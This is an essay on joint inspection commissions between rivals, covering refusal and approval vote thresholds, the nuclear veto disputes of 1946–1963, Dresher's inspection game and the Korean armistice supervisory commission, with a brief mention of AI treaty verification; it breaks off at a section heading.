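# Joint inspection bodies between rivals: who can refuse an inspection, and by what vote

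## What a joint verification body is and how its voting rule works

A joint verification body is a commission or council that rivals set up by agreement to decide on inspections or to judge what inspectors find. States have created such bodies to check limits on weapons, and governments and rebel movements have created them to check ceasefires. The members usually come from the rivals themselves, often alongside outsiders. Because the rivals distrust each other, their agreement has to settle in advance what happens when one side asks for an inspection and the other objects. It does this through a voting rule, which sets how many members must agree to stop an inspection or to start one. Interest in these bodies has recently spread to AI policy, since a treaty on training powerful AI systems would need some way to check chips and data centres. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification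 and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined the nuclear record for lessons that could apply to such a treaty.

The requesting party is the side that asks for an inspection, and the inspected party is the side whose site the inspectors would visit. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request.

### Why rivals want inspections and fear them

An inspector who can tell whether a base holds banned missiles can usually also see how soldiers guard it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this as the main obstacle to arms control. They argue that monitoring under an agreement must have a good enough chance of catching a cheat without giving the monitoring side so large a military advantage that it breaks the deal to exploit it.

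In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret and another watches it. The watcher can rely on spies and on national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence methods), or the first state can open itself to inspectors. The first state keeps its word when the reward it would forfeit, multiplied by the chance of being found out, is at least its expected gain from arming minus the cost of arming. Inspectors raise the chance of being found out, which helps the deal, but they also improve the watcher's prospects in a war. Where that second effect is strong, no degree of openness is both enough to deter secret arming and safe for the first state. In their reading, Iraq obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow its government.

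Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and finds officials quite open about the trade-off between inspections and security. In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz told colleagues they would have to weigh "the intrusiveness of inspections we require" against the effect on their own country's security. Baker lists pressures on negotiators besides the need to protect secrets, including the cost of inspections, disruption at the site, national sovereignty and the fear of biased inspectors. A rival could also use inspections as harassment, requesting one after another to halt work at a laboratory or to learn what is in it.

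Each side would like a rule that makes its rival's sites easy to inspect and its own hard to inspect. Since the same rule normally binds both, each has to decide whether being denied an inspection is worse than being unable to block one.

### Three decisions

A joint verification body may have to decide whether an inspection happens, how far into a site the inspectors may go, and what their findings mean. An agreement can assign these decisions to different decision-makers under different rules, so a side that cannot stop an inspection may still have considerable control over what the inspectors see.

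Agreements most naturally use a vote to decide whether to inspect, and the arithmetic below is mostly about that decision. The parties tend to bargain on the spot over how far inside the inspectors may go. For example, under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the requesting party draws a perimeter around the site. The inspected party may propose a wider one, and if the two sides have not agreed within 72 hours of the team's arrival at the location, the wider perimeter stands. The inspected party must still give some access within the requesting party's perimeter no later than 108 hours after the team enters the country.

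Once inspectors are inside, the rules of managed access let the inspected party protect secrets while still showing that it complies. It may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, or have the inspectors choose a sample of buildings to visit instead of seeing them all. In exchange, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion. None of this is put to a vote, and the parties can disagree about what counts as "reasonable effort". A rule that makes inspections easy to approve is much less useful if the hosts can then keep the team at the fence for the days it takes to clear a room.

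The member states usually decide what an inspection's findings mean. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, the inspectors report facts and describe the access they got. A council of member states then considers whether anyone broke the treaty, whether the request was within the treaty's scope, and whether the requesting party abused its right to ask. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* has a similar division of labour, and inspectors who disagree may attach their differing observations to the report. According to *Article IV*, an American government commentary on the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists' site, the treaty's technical staff have no power to state a conclusion about whether a country has complied. If too few members vote for a verdict, the body issues none, and each government draws its own conclusion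 from the report.

### Who sits on the body, and who inspects

Mutual nomination means that each side names some of the members. In the simplest version, each side names the same number and there are no other members. Neither side can outvote the other, so the vote is tied whenever the governments disagree and their nominees follow them. This makes the rule on ties the most important provision.

Rivals can add neutral members to break tied votes. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, a court for financial claims that does no inspecting, has nine members. Each government appoints three, and those six choose the other three from other countries. Under the *Tribunal Rules of Procedure* (2018), the six also choose one of the three neutrals as president. This arrangement needs a fallback because either party could otherwise paralyse the body by rejecting every candidate. At the tribunal, either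 government may ask an outside authority to choose.

A single outside chair is the smallest neutral presence a joint body can have. The agreement has to specify whether the chair votes, because a chair with a vote counts as one neutral member, while a chair who only runs the meetings cannot break a tie.

Treaties with many members tend to use an elected council. All the parties to *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* would elect its 51-member council from six geographical regions, with some seats rotating in alphabetical order. The two states in a dispute may hold one seat each, or none, but they will still have allies on the council.

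Investment arbitration offers some evidence of how far nominees vote for the side that named them. A foreign investor and a government each name one arbitrator, and a president completes the panel. In roughly 150 awards and decisions, van den Berg (2015), in *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent*, found 34 cases in which a party-appointed arbitrator wrote a separate opinion. In all 34, the losing side had appointed that arbitrator. Parties may simply pick people who already share their outlook, but an experiment suggests that the appointment itself also affects decisions. In *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* (2016), on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, researchers gave 266 arbitrators a short fictional case, told some of them at random that one party had appointed them, and asked who should bear the costs. Arbitrators who were told this were about 20 percentage points more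 likely to shift costs to the other party.

However, Peinhardt and Miller (2026), in *Dissenting for career advancement*, found that 86% of the arbitration cases in their data ended unanimously, so the losing side's appointee usually joined the decision. But arbitrators are supposed to be independent, and their next appointment as president of a panel depends on looking even-handed. Members of an arms control commission are often serving officials under instructions from their governments. It is therefore safer to design a voting rule on the assumption that each side's nominees will vote as a block.

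The choice of inspectors is separate from the choice of members. In *Who Watches*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) classified 99 verification arrangements from 31 agreements. In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other directly in 58 of 61 arrangements. International institutions ran only 21% of all the arrangements, but 9 of the 13 that dealt with challenges. It is hard to tell whether suspicion or the number of members explains this pattern, because there are only 13 such cases and international institutions appear mostly in agreements with many members.

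Even when an international staff carries out inspections, states still want a say in who inspects them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, the staff circulate a list of proposed inspectors, and each state has 30 days to reject names on it. Rejected inspectors cannot work on that state's territory. A state can also object to an inspector later, and the objection takes effect after another 30 days, but once the state has notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from that team. Otherwise, it could refuse an inspection by refusing the inspectors. For challenge inspections, the Convention also bars nationals of the requesting and inspected parties from the team.

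### Refusal votes, approval votes and consensus

A refusal vote stops an inspection that would otherwise go ahead. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, this takes three quarters of the council. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty instead uses an approval vote, which means the requesting party must win thirty out of fifty-one votes before an inspection can begin. According to the Federation of American Scientists commentary, negotiators of the test ban called these the "red light" and "green light" processes.

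Refusal votes and approval votes lead to different outcomes when the body fails to decide because members stay away, abstain, or split evenly. The inspection goes ahead under a refusal vote once the time for voting runs out, but it does not take place under an approval vote. A government that doesn't vote because it wants to stay out of the dispute therefore helps the requesting party under a refusal vote and the inspected party under an approval vote.

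Under a consensus rule, any member can block a decision by objecting. If approving an inspection requires consensus, the inspected party can veto every inspection of its own sites, provided that it or an ally has a seat. If refusing one requires consensus, the requesting party's own member can prevent the refusal by objecting. An agreement that requires "consensus" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies whether an inspection goes ahead while members disagree. Some consensus rules allow a vote if consensus fails. Under *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, if the full conference cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, the president defers the vote for 24 hours to seek agreement, after which two thirds of those voting can normally decide.

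### The arithmetic of blocking

Take a body of n members in which a decision requires q votes. The blocking group, meaning the smallest number of members who can prevent the decision by withholding their votes, has

n − q + 1

members. If that many hold back, only q − 1 votes remain, one too few.

The formula applies when the threshold is a share of all members. Some rules count only members who are present and voting, and then n is the number of votes cast. In a nine-member body with a two-thirds rule, a decision needs six votes if all members are counted, so four members can block it. If three members abstain under a present-and-voting rule, a decision needs only four votes, and three votes against can block it.

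Suppose each side names four members and there is one neutral member, so n is nine. The inspected party must gather votes in a refusal vote, and the requesting party must gather them in an approval vote. Either way, that party starts with four votes.

| Threshold | Blocking group | What the side gathering votes needs besides its own four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | the neutral |
| 6 | 4 | the neutral and one of the rival's nominees |
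| 7 | 3 | the neutral and two of the rival's nominees |
| 8 | 2 | the neutral and three of the rival's nominees |
| 9 | 1 | everyone |

If refusal takes five votes, the inspected party needs only the neutral member to join its own nominees, so the neutral decides every contested case. Raising the threshold to seven means the inspected party also needs two of its rival's nominees, so the requesting party can lose one of its four and still get its inspection. In practice, the seven-vote rule is close to inspection on demand, because a request fails only if at least two of the requesting party's own nominees vote to refuse it.

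If the same seven votes are instead needed to approve an inspection, the positions reverse. Any three members can then block one, so the inspected party's four nominees can stop every inspection, whatever the evidence and whatever the neutral member thinks.

If each side nominates m members and there are t neutrals, the body has 2m + t members. A side that wants to refuse an inspection has m votes of its own and can get at most t more from the neutrals. If refusal takes m votes or fewer, the side can refuse on its own. If it takes from m + 1 to m + t votes, the side can refuse with enough neutral votes. If it takes more than m + t, the side needs votes from some of its rival's nominees, even if every neutral supports it.

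The threshold m + t also matters in an approval vote. Substituting n = 2m + t into the formula for the blocking group shows that the inspected party's m nominees are enough to block an inspection exactly when the approval threshold is greater than m + t. A high threshold thus protects the requesting party in a refusal vote and the inspected party in an approval vote. The phrase "strong majority requirement" is therefore ambiguous unless one knows whether members vote to approve inspections or to refuse them.

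The formula also shows that extra neutrals give drafters more thresholds at which neither side controls the outcome. On a nine-member body with a single neutral, only a threshold of five lets the neutral decide, assuming each side's nominees vote with it. With three members a side and three neutrals, as at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, a side needs one neutral's vote to reach a threshold of four, two to reach five and three to reach six. Drafters can therefore make inspections somewhat easier or harder to stop without handing control to either side, but the parties then quarrel over the appointment of the neutrals instead.

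### What each rule costs

A high threshold for refusing inspections encourages abusive requests. A party can request an inspection to see a rival's secrets or to be a nuisance, and the body will seldom have the votes to stop it. Drafters have tried to compensate by penalizing abuse afterward. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if the council finds abuse, it considers whether the requesting party should bear some of the cost. Under *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, a state whose request the council rejects as frivolous or abusive can temporarily lose its rights to request inspections and sit on the council. These penalties also need votes, so a state with enough allies can avoid them and keep making requests. Managed access probably does more to protect the inspected party, because it limits what even a malicious inspection can reveal.

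An approval vote with a high threshold can keep violations hidden, because a cheating state that controls a blocking group never has to admit an inspector. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, that state remains closed to monitoring, and its rival must again rely on satellites and spies. Even an approved inspection may come late. Some traces of a nuclear explosion are short-lived, according to the Federation of American Scientists commentary, so inspectors could lose the evidence if the vote is delayed.

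The history of nuclear inspections gives some idea of what can change when suspect sites are easier to visit. Baker recounts that the older international system repeatedly failed to detect secret sites, as much because it concentrated on sites that states had declared as because of any voting rule. Later agreements made it politically much easier to visit suspect sites. Inspectors now investigate them far more often, and Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened system.

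## The dispute over the veto in atomic control and test-ban talks, 1946–1963

The first attempt to put nuclear technology under international inspection ran into trouble over a voting rule. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls, and on 14 June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to it. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority to own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world and to license and inspect the rest. Once this system was working and the penalties for breaking its rules were in place, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

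Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed, so each of the five could shield itself. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic weapons: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." The argument was partly that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and the Council could easily spend much of that time debating. Baruch objected to a veto on punishment, but by December the commission's draft report went further and recommended that no government have a veto over the Authority's work, including its inspections.

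The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to start with a ban on atomic weapons. A telegram from Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, relayed Gromyko's rival proposal for an agreement to ban the weapons and destroy existing stocks, which only the United States then had. When the commission met to vote on 30 December, the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) cabled home Gromyko's three main objections to the report: that it did not place the control system under the Security Council, that its proposals on the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter, and that it did not make the ban the first step. Ten members voted for the report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

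That count gave the Soviet Union good reason to want a veto, since it could expect to lose most votes by a similar margin. But a different voting rule probably would not have saved the plan. According to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and the foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6 in 1948, without Soviet consent, and in September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had set off its own atomic explosion.

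### The control commission at Geneva

On 31 October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva on a treaty to end nuclear tests. The dispute in these talks was over a veto on inspections. Seismic stations could record an underground explosion but often could not tell it from an earthquake, and only a visit to the site could provide definite proof. Jacobson and Stein reconstructed the talks in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966) from the conference records and interviews with participants, including President Eisenhower and most of the American scientists involved.

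The three governments soon agreed on a joint control commission of seven states to verify the treaty. They would be permanent members, and a conference of all the treaty's parties would elect the other four. They disagreed on how the commission would send out inspectors. Under the Western plan, an international team would inspect the site without a vote if the instruments recorded an event that met certain technical criteria and nobody could identify it as natural. Under the Soviet plan, the commission would ask the host government for an explanation and then decide whether an inspection was necessary, and all three nuclear powers had to agree. If one refused, the commission could only report the disagreement to the treaty's other parties and to the Security Council.

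On 30 January 1959 the Soviet Union submitted a list of seven kinds of decision that would need four of seven votes, including those of all three nuclear powers. The list included sending inspectors, accusing a state of a violation and approving the budget. Any one of the nuclear powers could therefore block these decisions, even though four votes was only a bare majority.

Jacobson and Stein trace the Soviet position to experience in the United Nations, where the Western powers could usually command a majority and the organisation regularly acted against Soviet wishes. Soviet doctrine also held that no international body could be truly neutral. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, preferred to say that each side would "control" the other, in the French sense of checking on it. The Soviet suspicion that inspectors would look for more than nuclear tests had some basis, since one of the gains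 the CIA expected from a test ban was that it would "open up" the Soviet Union.

Some American officials found the dispute useful. New data from American tests in October 1958 indicated that the planned network could reliably detect underground explosions only above about 20 kilotons, rather than 5. This meant many more doubtful events, and therefore many more possible inspections. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought there was "not one chance in a hundred" that the Soviets would accept adequate controls. He considered Soviet insistence on the veto the best issue on which to leave the talks. Eisenhower still wanted a treaty, and in April 1959 the next secretary of state, Christian Herter, told the delegation to accept a full ban if the Soviets gave up the veto and allowed enough inspections.

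The veto list shrank considerably that year. The Western powers agreed that choosing the organisation's chief administrator would require the consent of all three nuclear powers. They also agreed that the organisation itself would not accuse anyone of a violation, which removed the need for a veto on accusations. By the end of November the Soviet Union had offered to give up its veto on inspections too, if the West accepted a fixed number each year.

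### Seats and the three-headed administrator

Without a veto, the number of seats each camp held on the commission mattered much more. The West wanted three Western members, two from the Soviet side and two neutrals. The Soviet Union wanted three from each side and one neutral. In 1961 the Kennedy administration, with British agreement, offered the two sides equal numbers of seats on a larger commission of eleven. If each camp votes together, decisions by simple majority would work as follows under the three schemes.

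| Western, Soviet and neutral seats | Votes needed | The West needs | The Soviet side needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 2, 2 | 4 | one neutral | both neutrals |
| 3, 3, 1 | 4 | the neutral | the neutral |
| 4, 4, 3 | 6 | two neutrals | two neutrals |

In the test-ban talks, the West wanted the seven-member control commission to pass its budget by a two-thirds vote. That would take five votes, so any three members could block it. In December 1959 the Soviet Union offered to give up its veto on the budget in exchange for three seats. Western delegates pointed out that three seats would still let it block the budget, and a control organisation cannot inspect anything without money. In 1961 the West conceded the point and offered each nuclear power a veto over the total budget.

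The two sides also fought over the staff of the seismic stations. The West at first wanted no host-country nationals there, while the Soviet Union wanted almost all the staff to be host-country nationals. They eventually agreed that one third would be Soviet, one third British and American, and one third from other countries, but then could not settle how to divide the last third.

When the talks resumed on 21 March 1961, Tsarapkin demanded, before hearing the Western offer, that a council of three replace the single administrator, with one member each for the Western states, the Soviet bloc and the neutrals. The two sides had previously accepted a single administrator, probably from an uncommitted country, with deputies from both camps. Asked whether the council members would vote and whether they had to be unanimous, he would say only that they would "act in agreement".

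This would have brought the veto back at a later stage. Even if the commission had approved an inspection, or the treaty had guaranteed one, any of the three could have held up sending the team. In a telegram three days later, *Supnu 1428 from Geneva, March 24*, the American delegate, Arthur Dean, called the plan an "absolute veto." He listed five possible Soviet motives, including delay, a wish to blame Washington for a breakdown, and fear of setting a precedent for wider disarmament talks, but admitted that the delegation could not tell which was right. Time's *Russia* reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called the three-headed executive "not negotiable" and connected it to a quarrel with the UN secretary-general, Dag Hammarskjöld, over the Congo. If that was the real reason, the change had little to do with nuclear tests.

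By late April, John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, had concluded that the Soviet negotiators were trying to avoid a prompt treaty, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. The Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn. In November it proposed a treaty that would rely entirely on each country's own detection systems, with no international inspections.

### The yearly quota

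A quota avoids the veto because the treaty sets in advance how many inspections each side may demand a year. Within that number, the requesting party chooses which suspicious events to inspect, and the inspected party must admit the team without a commission vote on each case. The quota also limits how much of the inspected party's territory foreigners can see.

The West was as reluctant as the Soviet Union to let neutrals choose the sites. In August 1962 the Americans and British proposed a treaty under which the inspectors could all come from nonaligned countries. Burma's delegate then suggested that the commission should also choose which events to inspect. The Western powers refused because, according to Jacobson and Stein, they were counting on their own intelligence to help them use the inspection quota well. The Soviet Union rejected the whole treaty because inspections were still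 compulsory, and said the West wanted inspections in order to gather military information, especially on targets.

The American and Soviet offers came closest early in 1963. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, the Soviet Union agreed in January to three inspections a year, as it had proposed between 1959 and 1961, while the United States spoke of 10 to 12. The United States later came down to seven, but the Soviet Union stayed at three.

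The gap of four inspections a year may not have been all that prevented a complete test ban. Jacobson and Stein judge that by mid-1960, when progress slowed sharply, the remaining disputes over the control organisation were no longer the main obstacle, because the two sides had already compromised on so much. The State Department summary puts more weight on the downing of an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960 and on a disagreement about small underground tests. In 1962 Mexico's delegate, Luis Padilla Nervo, said that inspection was only the apparent cause of the deadlock, which he attributed to domestic politics, prestige, suspicion, and each side's hope that more tests would bring a military advantage.

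### A treaty without inspections

In the end, the negotiators left out the tests that would have required inspections. Senator Albert Gore had proposed this in November 1958, soon after the talks began. After a week with the American delegation, he urged Eisenhower to stop tests in the atmosphere and seek a treaty banning only those, since existing national systems could detect them. The administration did not take this up. It wanted a complete ban, and many in the State Department were eager for the world to see an international control system in operation.

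The Western powers formally proposed a partial ban in August 1962, alongside their comprehensive treaty. It covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and set up no control organisation. The Soviet Union at first refused, saying the ban would "legalize" underground tests, but had changed its mind by July 1963. According to the 25 July news report *Agreement reached on nuclear test ban*, the Western delegates in Moscow could not persuade Gromyko to accept on-site inspection, so the treaty left underground tests out. The three governments initialled it on 25 July, after ten days of negotiation.

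National technical means were good enough for most of what remained, because a test above ground spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect. American officials told the Senate in 1962 that they could miss atmospheric tests below one kiloton inside the Soviet Union and could not identify a test in a Soviet lake without an inspection, but they accepted these gaps. Underground testing continued, and negotiators did not agree on a voting rule for inspecting it until the 1996 test-ban treaty.

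### Dresher's inspection game

While the diplomats argued over quotas, Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, studied how best to use one. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of events, such as seismic events under a test ban, and a rival who may try to hide a violation among them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes and extends Dresher's game.

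Suppose the inspected party has n occasions to cheat and the inspector has m inspections. The inspected party cheats at most once, and it sees every inspection, so it always knows how many are left. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none, and the inspected party's score is the opposite. An inspection during a violation always catches it, which ends the game. Let v(n, m) be the inspector's average score when both sides play as well as they can.

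If there are at least as many inspections as occasions, the inspector can check every occasion and the other side complies, so v(n, m) = 0. If occasions remain but no inspections do, the other side cheats freely, so v(n, 0) = −1. In between, the inspector's score depends on what both sides do at the next occasion.

| | Other side complies | Other side cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect | v(n−1, m−1) | +1 |
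| Do not inspect | v(n−1, m) | −1 |

Neither side can afford to be predictable, so both choose at random. The inspector inspects with a probability p that gives the same average score whether the other side complies or cheats:

p·v(n−1, m−1) + (1−p)·v(n−1, m) = p − (1−p) = 2p − 1

Solving this for p and substituting it into 2p − 1 gives the recursion

v(n, m) = [v(n−1, m) + v(n−1, m−1)] / [v(n−1, m) − v(n−1, m−1) + 2].

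With two occasions and one inspection, v(1, 1) = 0 and v(1, 0) = −1. So v(2, 1) = (0 − 1)/(0 + 1 + 2) = −1/3, and the inspector inspects the first occasion with probability 1/3. With three occasions and one inspection, v(2, 1) = −1/3 and v(2, 0) = −1, so v(3, 1) = (−4/3)/(8/3) = −1/2. The inspector checks the first occasion with probability only 1/4 and, if the inspection is still unused, checks the second with probability 1/3. Half the time, the inspector still has the inspection at the third occasion, where it stops the other side from cheating. An unused inspection deters cheating, and the inspected party is free to cheat once it has seen the last one.

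Dresher also found a general solution. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then

v(n, m) = −C(n−1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)].

As a rough illustration of the stakes in the quota dispute, suppose there were twenty suspicious events in a year and the inspected party could hide one test among them. The inspector's score would be about −0.72 with the three inspections that the Soviet Union offered, −0.37 with seven and −0.15 with ten. On these assumptions, the difference between three and seven was substantial, though a side that could rule out most of the events by other means would need far fewer inspections.

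Von Stengel shows that in a version of the game where both sides lose something when a violation is discovered, the inspector can do better by announcing the random schedule in advance and sticking to it. The inspected party then complies for as long as any inspections remain.

### Adding the vote

In Dresher's game, an inspector who decides to inspect always can. Where a joint verification body votes, the request may fail. Let s be the probability that a request survives the vote and d the probability that an inspection then detects the violation. A cheat is caught with probability s·d. If being caught costs P and getting away with it is worth G, cheating does not pay when

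s·d·P > (1 − s·d)·G,

or, in other words, when P/G is greater than (1 − s·d)/(s·d).

If inspectors find a violation half the time, d = 0.5. When a rule allows nine in ten requests, s·d is 0.45 and the penalty must exceed about 1.2 times the gain. When it allows only three in ten, s·d is 0.15 and the penalty must exceed about 5.7 times the gain. Better inspectors cannot fully make up for this. With s = 0.3, the penalty would have to be more than 2.3 times the gain even if inspectors never missed a violation. If the violator has a veto and always uses it, s is zero and no penalty is large enough.

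A quota removes the vote but similarly lowers the chance of being caught, because most events go uninspected. If the requesting party picked three events out of twenty at random, and its inspectors again found a violation half the time, the penalty would have to exceed about 12 times the gain to deter cheating. With seven inspections, it would have to exceed about 4.7 times the gain. The Western powers had good reason to insist, as they did, on choosing the events themselves, since intelligence about which events were suspicious could make up for a small quota.

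The formula treats s as a fixed number, but members of a commission look at the evidence before they vote, and a clumsy cheat would probably lose more votes than a careful one. It also assumes that somebody noticed the event and requested an inspection. It omits false alarms and the harm to an honest state of letting inspectors near its secrets, which was the Soviet Union's stated objection throughout. Some other simplifications matter less. Von Stengel allows several violations with different rewards and finds that the inspector's best schedule stays the same, even if the inspector never learns of undetected violations.

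### After detection

The penalty P is the most doubtful term in the formula because the model does not specify who would impose it. Fred Iklé, also at RAND, had already raised this problem in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), arguing that the risk of detection will deter a violator only if the violator expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. The better-known version is his January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) quotes at length and reassesses in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

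Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly, and thought economic sanctions would be hard to sustain. The injured country might also decide it had more important business with the violator. That left military responses. The injured country could restore the balance that existed before the agreement, for example by resuming its own tests, but then a cheat who was caught would be no worse off than if there had been no treaty. Iklé summed up this view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the formula, P would be close to zero, and cheating would be worthwhile under any voting rule unless detection was certain. To deter a violator, the injured country had to be ready to do more than restore the balance, which meant spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race.

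The Kennedy administration relied on a similar threat. According to Jacobson and Stein, it decided in 1962 that readiness to answer a violation with a quick series of tests would deter better than any treaty provision. They also point out that, under the withdrawal clause in the Western drafts, a government that wanted to leave because of a suspected secret test would first have to make its case to all the signatories, many of whom might care more about keeping the treaty alive than about Western security.

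Roberts found that governments had far more ways to respond to violations by 2001, including specialised treaty bodies and a larger role for the Security Council. But they often had little wish to use them when a violation did not threaten them directly. East Asian states, for example, had shown little interest in Iraq's weapons, and Middle Eastern states had shown not much more interest in North Korea's. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington is still "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

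## Truce commissions in Korea and Indochina, 1953–1973

While the great powers argued over a veto in atomic control, negotiators in Asia wrote inspection rules for truces. The armistice of 27 July 1953 stopped the Korean War between the American-led United Nations Command, which fought on South Korea's side, and the armies of North Korea and China. It barred both sides from building up their forces in Korea and set up a joint commission of four countries to verify that they complied. The truces in Vietnam in 1954 and 1973 had similar commissions. The negotiators chose the members of all three to balance the communist and Western camps but gave each commission a different voting rule.

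### Four neutrals in Korea

The United Nations Command had wanted each side to inspect the other without restriction. Zala, Steiner and Bär (2023), in *Die Schweiz und die NNSC*, a collection of Swiss diplomatic documents, recount that the communist side refused and in December 1951 proposed neutral inspectors at a few agreed ports instead. The UN Command named Sweden, Switzerland and Norway, and the communist side named Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. The Command would not accept the Soviet Union as a neutral, so in May 1952 each side dropped one name, leaving two nominees from each side.

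The *Armistice Agreement for the Restoration of the South Korean State* (USC US-China Institute, 1953) counted as neutral any nation whose combat forces had not fought in Korea, so Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified although both were Soviet allies. They and the other two members, Sweden and Switzerland, each appointed one senior officer to the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, which had twenty inspection teams. Each team had at least four officers, half from Sweden and Switzerland and half from Poland and Czechoslovakia. Even a sub-team of two needed one officer from each pair. Ten teams were stationed at the ports of entry, the only places where troops and weapons could legally enter or leave. These were Inchon, Taegu, Pusan, Kangnung and Kunsan in the South, and Sinuiju, Chongjin, Hungnam, Manpo and Sinanju in the North. The other ten teams were mobile and investigated suspected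 violations elsewhere.

The armistice let this commission's members adopt their own rules of procedure and act whenever equal numbers from the two pairs were present, but it set no voting threshold. A two-to-two split produced no decision, so either pair could block a decision by voting together.

The armistice was less clear about what happened to an inspection request when the commission was tied. The senior officer of either side could request an inspection of a suspected violation, and the commission was supposed to investigate "without delay". But the inspection teams took their orders from the commission, and the text had no procedure for sending out a team while the members disagreed. In practice, the commission therefore voted on whether to approve each request, although the armistice did not mention such a vote. Ties also affected findings, since a report by only some members of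 a team counted merely as information.

The belligerents sat on a separate Military Armistice Commission, which had five officers from each side and no chairman, and could settle violations only by negotiation. In the demilitarized zone, a strip four kilometres wide, and in the Han River estuary, the senior officer of either side could send out a joint observer team without the other's consent, as long as this used no more than half of the available teams. The negotiators provided clearly for inspections without a vote only in these two areas.

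The even split was particularly awkward for Switzerland, which wanted to be neutral in each dispute as well as in the war. According to Zala and colleagues, the Polish and Czechoslovak members voted together, so a Swiss abstention always decided the vote in the North's favor. The Swiss had to keep voting with Sweden to restore the balance, which made them look like advocates for the UN Command.

### Who instructed the Polish and Czechoslovak members

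The strongest evidence that nominees voted with their camp comes from the communist side's own files. In *Korean Security and the 65 Year Search for Peace*, Smetánka describes records in the Czech Foreign Ministry's archives of about fifty secret meetings between September 1953 and June 1954. Czechoslovak and Polish delegates met Chinese and North Korean officers about twice a week, roughly as often as the commission met. Typically, a Chinese officer explained the situation and told the delegates what line to take at the commission's next session.

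One of these meetings concerned an airfield at Uiju, near the Chinese border. On 12 October 1953 the UN Command asked for an inspection there because it suspected that North Korea had brought in jet fighters in transport containers after the armistice. The Chinese officer told the delegates to dispute the accusation and the need for an inspection, and to delay the team if they could not stop it. "We need to gain time," he said. The delegates argued in the commission, and the team arrived on the afternoon of 14 October. A week after the request, the Czechoslovak delegate complained to his allies that they had wasted more than 46 hours in which they could have emptied the airfield.

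*The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson 2006) describes the inspection using Swiss and Swedish accounts. The inspectors found no containers, but there were fighter planes at the base. The Swiss member asked for the airfield's log to see whether the planes had arrived after the armistice, and the base commander refused. The Czechoslovak members wanted a joint report stating that the planes had been there during the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not sign it, so the Military Armistice Commission received no report.

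The surviving records cover only about half of the secret meetings, but they are much better evidence than the UN Command's complaints, because the communist allies kept them for their own use and had no reason to exaggerate their control over the delegates. Smetánka rejects another Czech writer's suggestion that the Swiss and Swedes served the UN Command in a similar way. The Swiss government was uneasy about its position, and its foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, told the cabinet in 1952 that Switzerland would be the neutral of one warring party. But the Swiss and Swedish members at first agreed to Polish and Czechoslovak requests for wider inspections in the South, and their governments later resisted American pressure to leave the commission.

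In April 1954 Switzerland and Sweden warned that they might reconsider taking part, and the Chinese instructions softened within days. That August, Premier Zhou Enlai called the delegates to Beijing and told them to keep the commission busy, get on better with the Swiss and Swedes, and make sure the Americans got the blame if it collapsed. Tomek, in the same volume, writes that in September all four delegations agreed on their first joint report on troop rotation and military equipment. The main change was in what China wanted from the commission, which still had the same four members and could still deadlock two against two.

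Tomek also finds that Czechoslovak delegates cautiously began refusing to put forward North Korean and Chinese accusations in the 1960s, after the Soviet Union and China had fallen out. The split weakened the delegates' loyalty to the communist alliance.

### Obstruction in both halves of Korea

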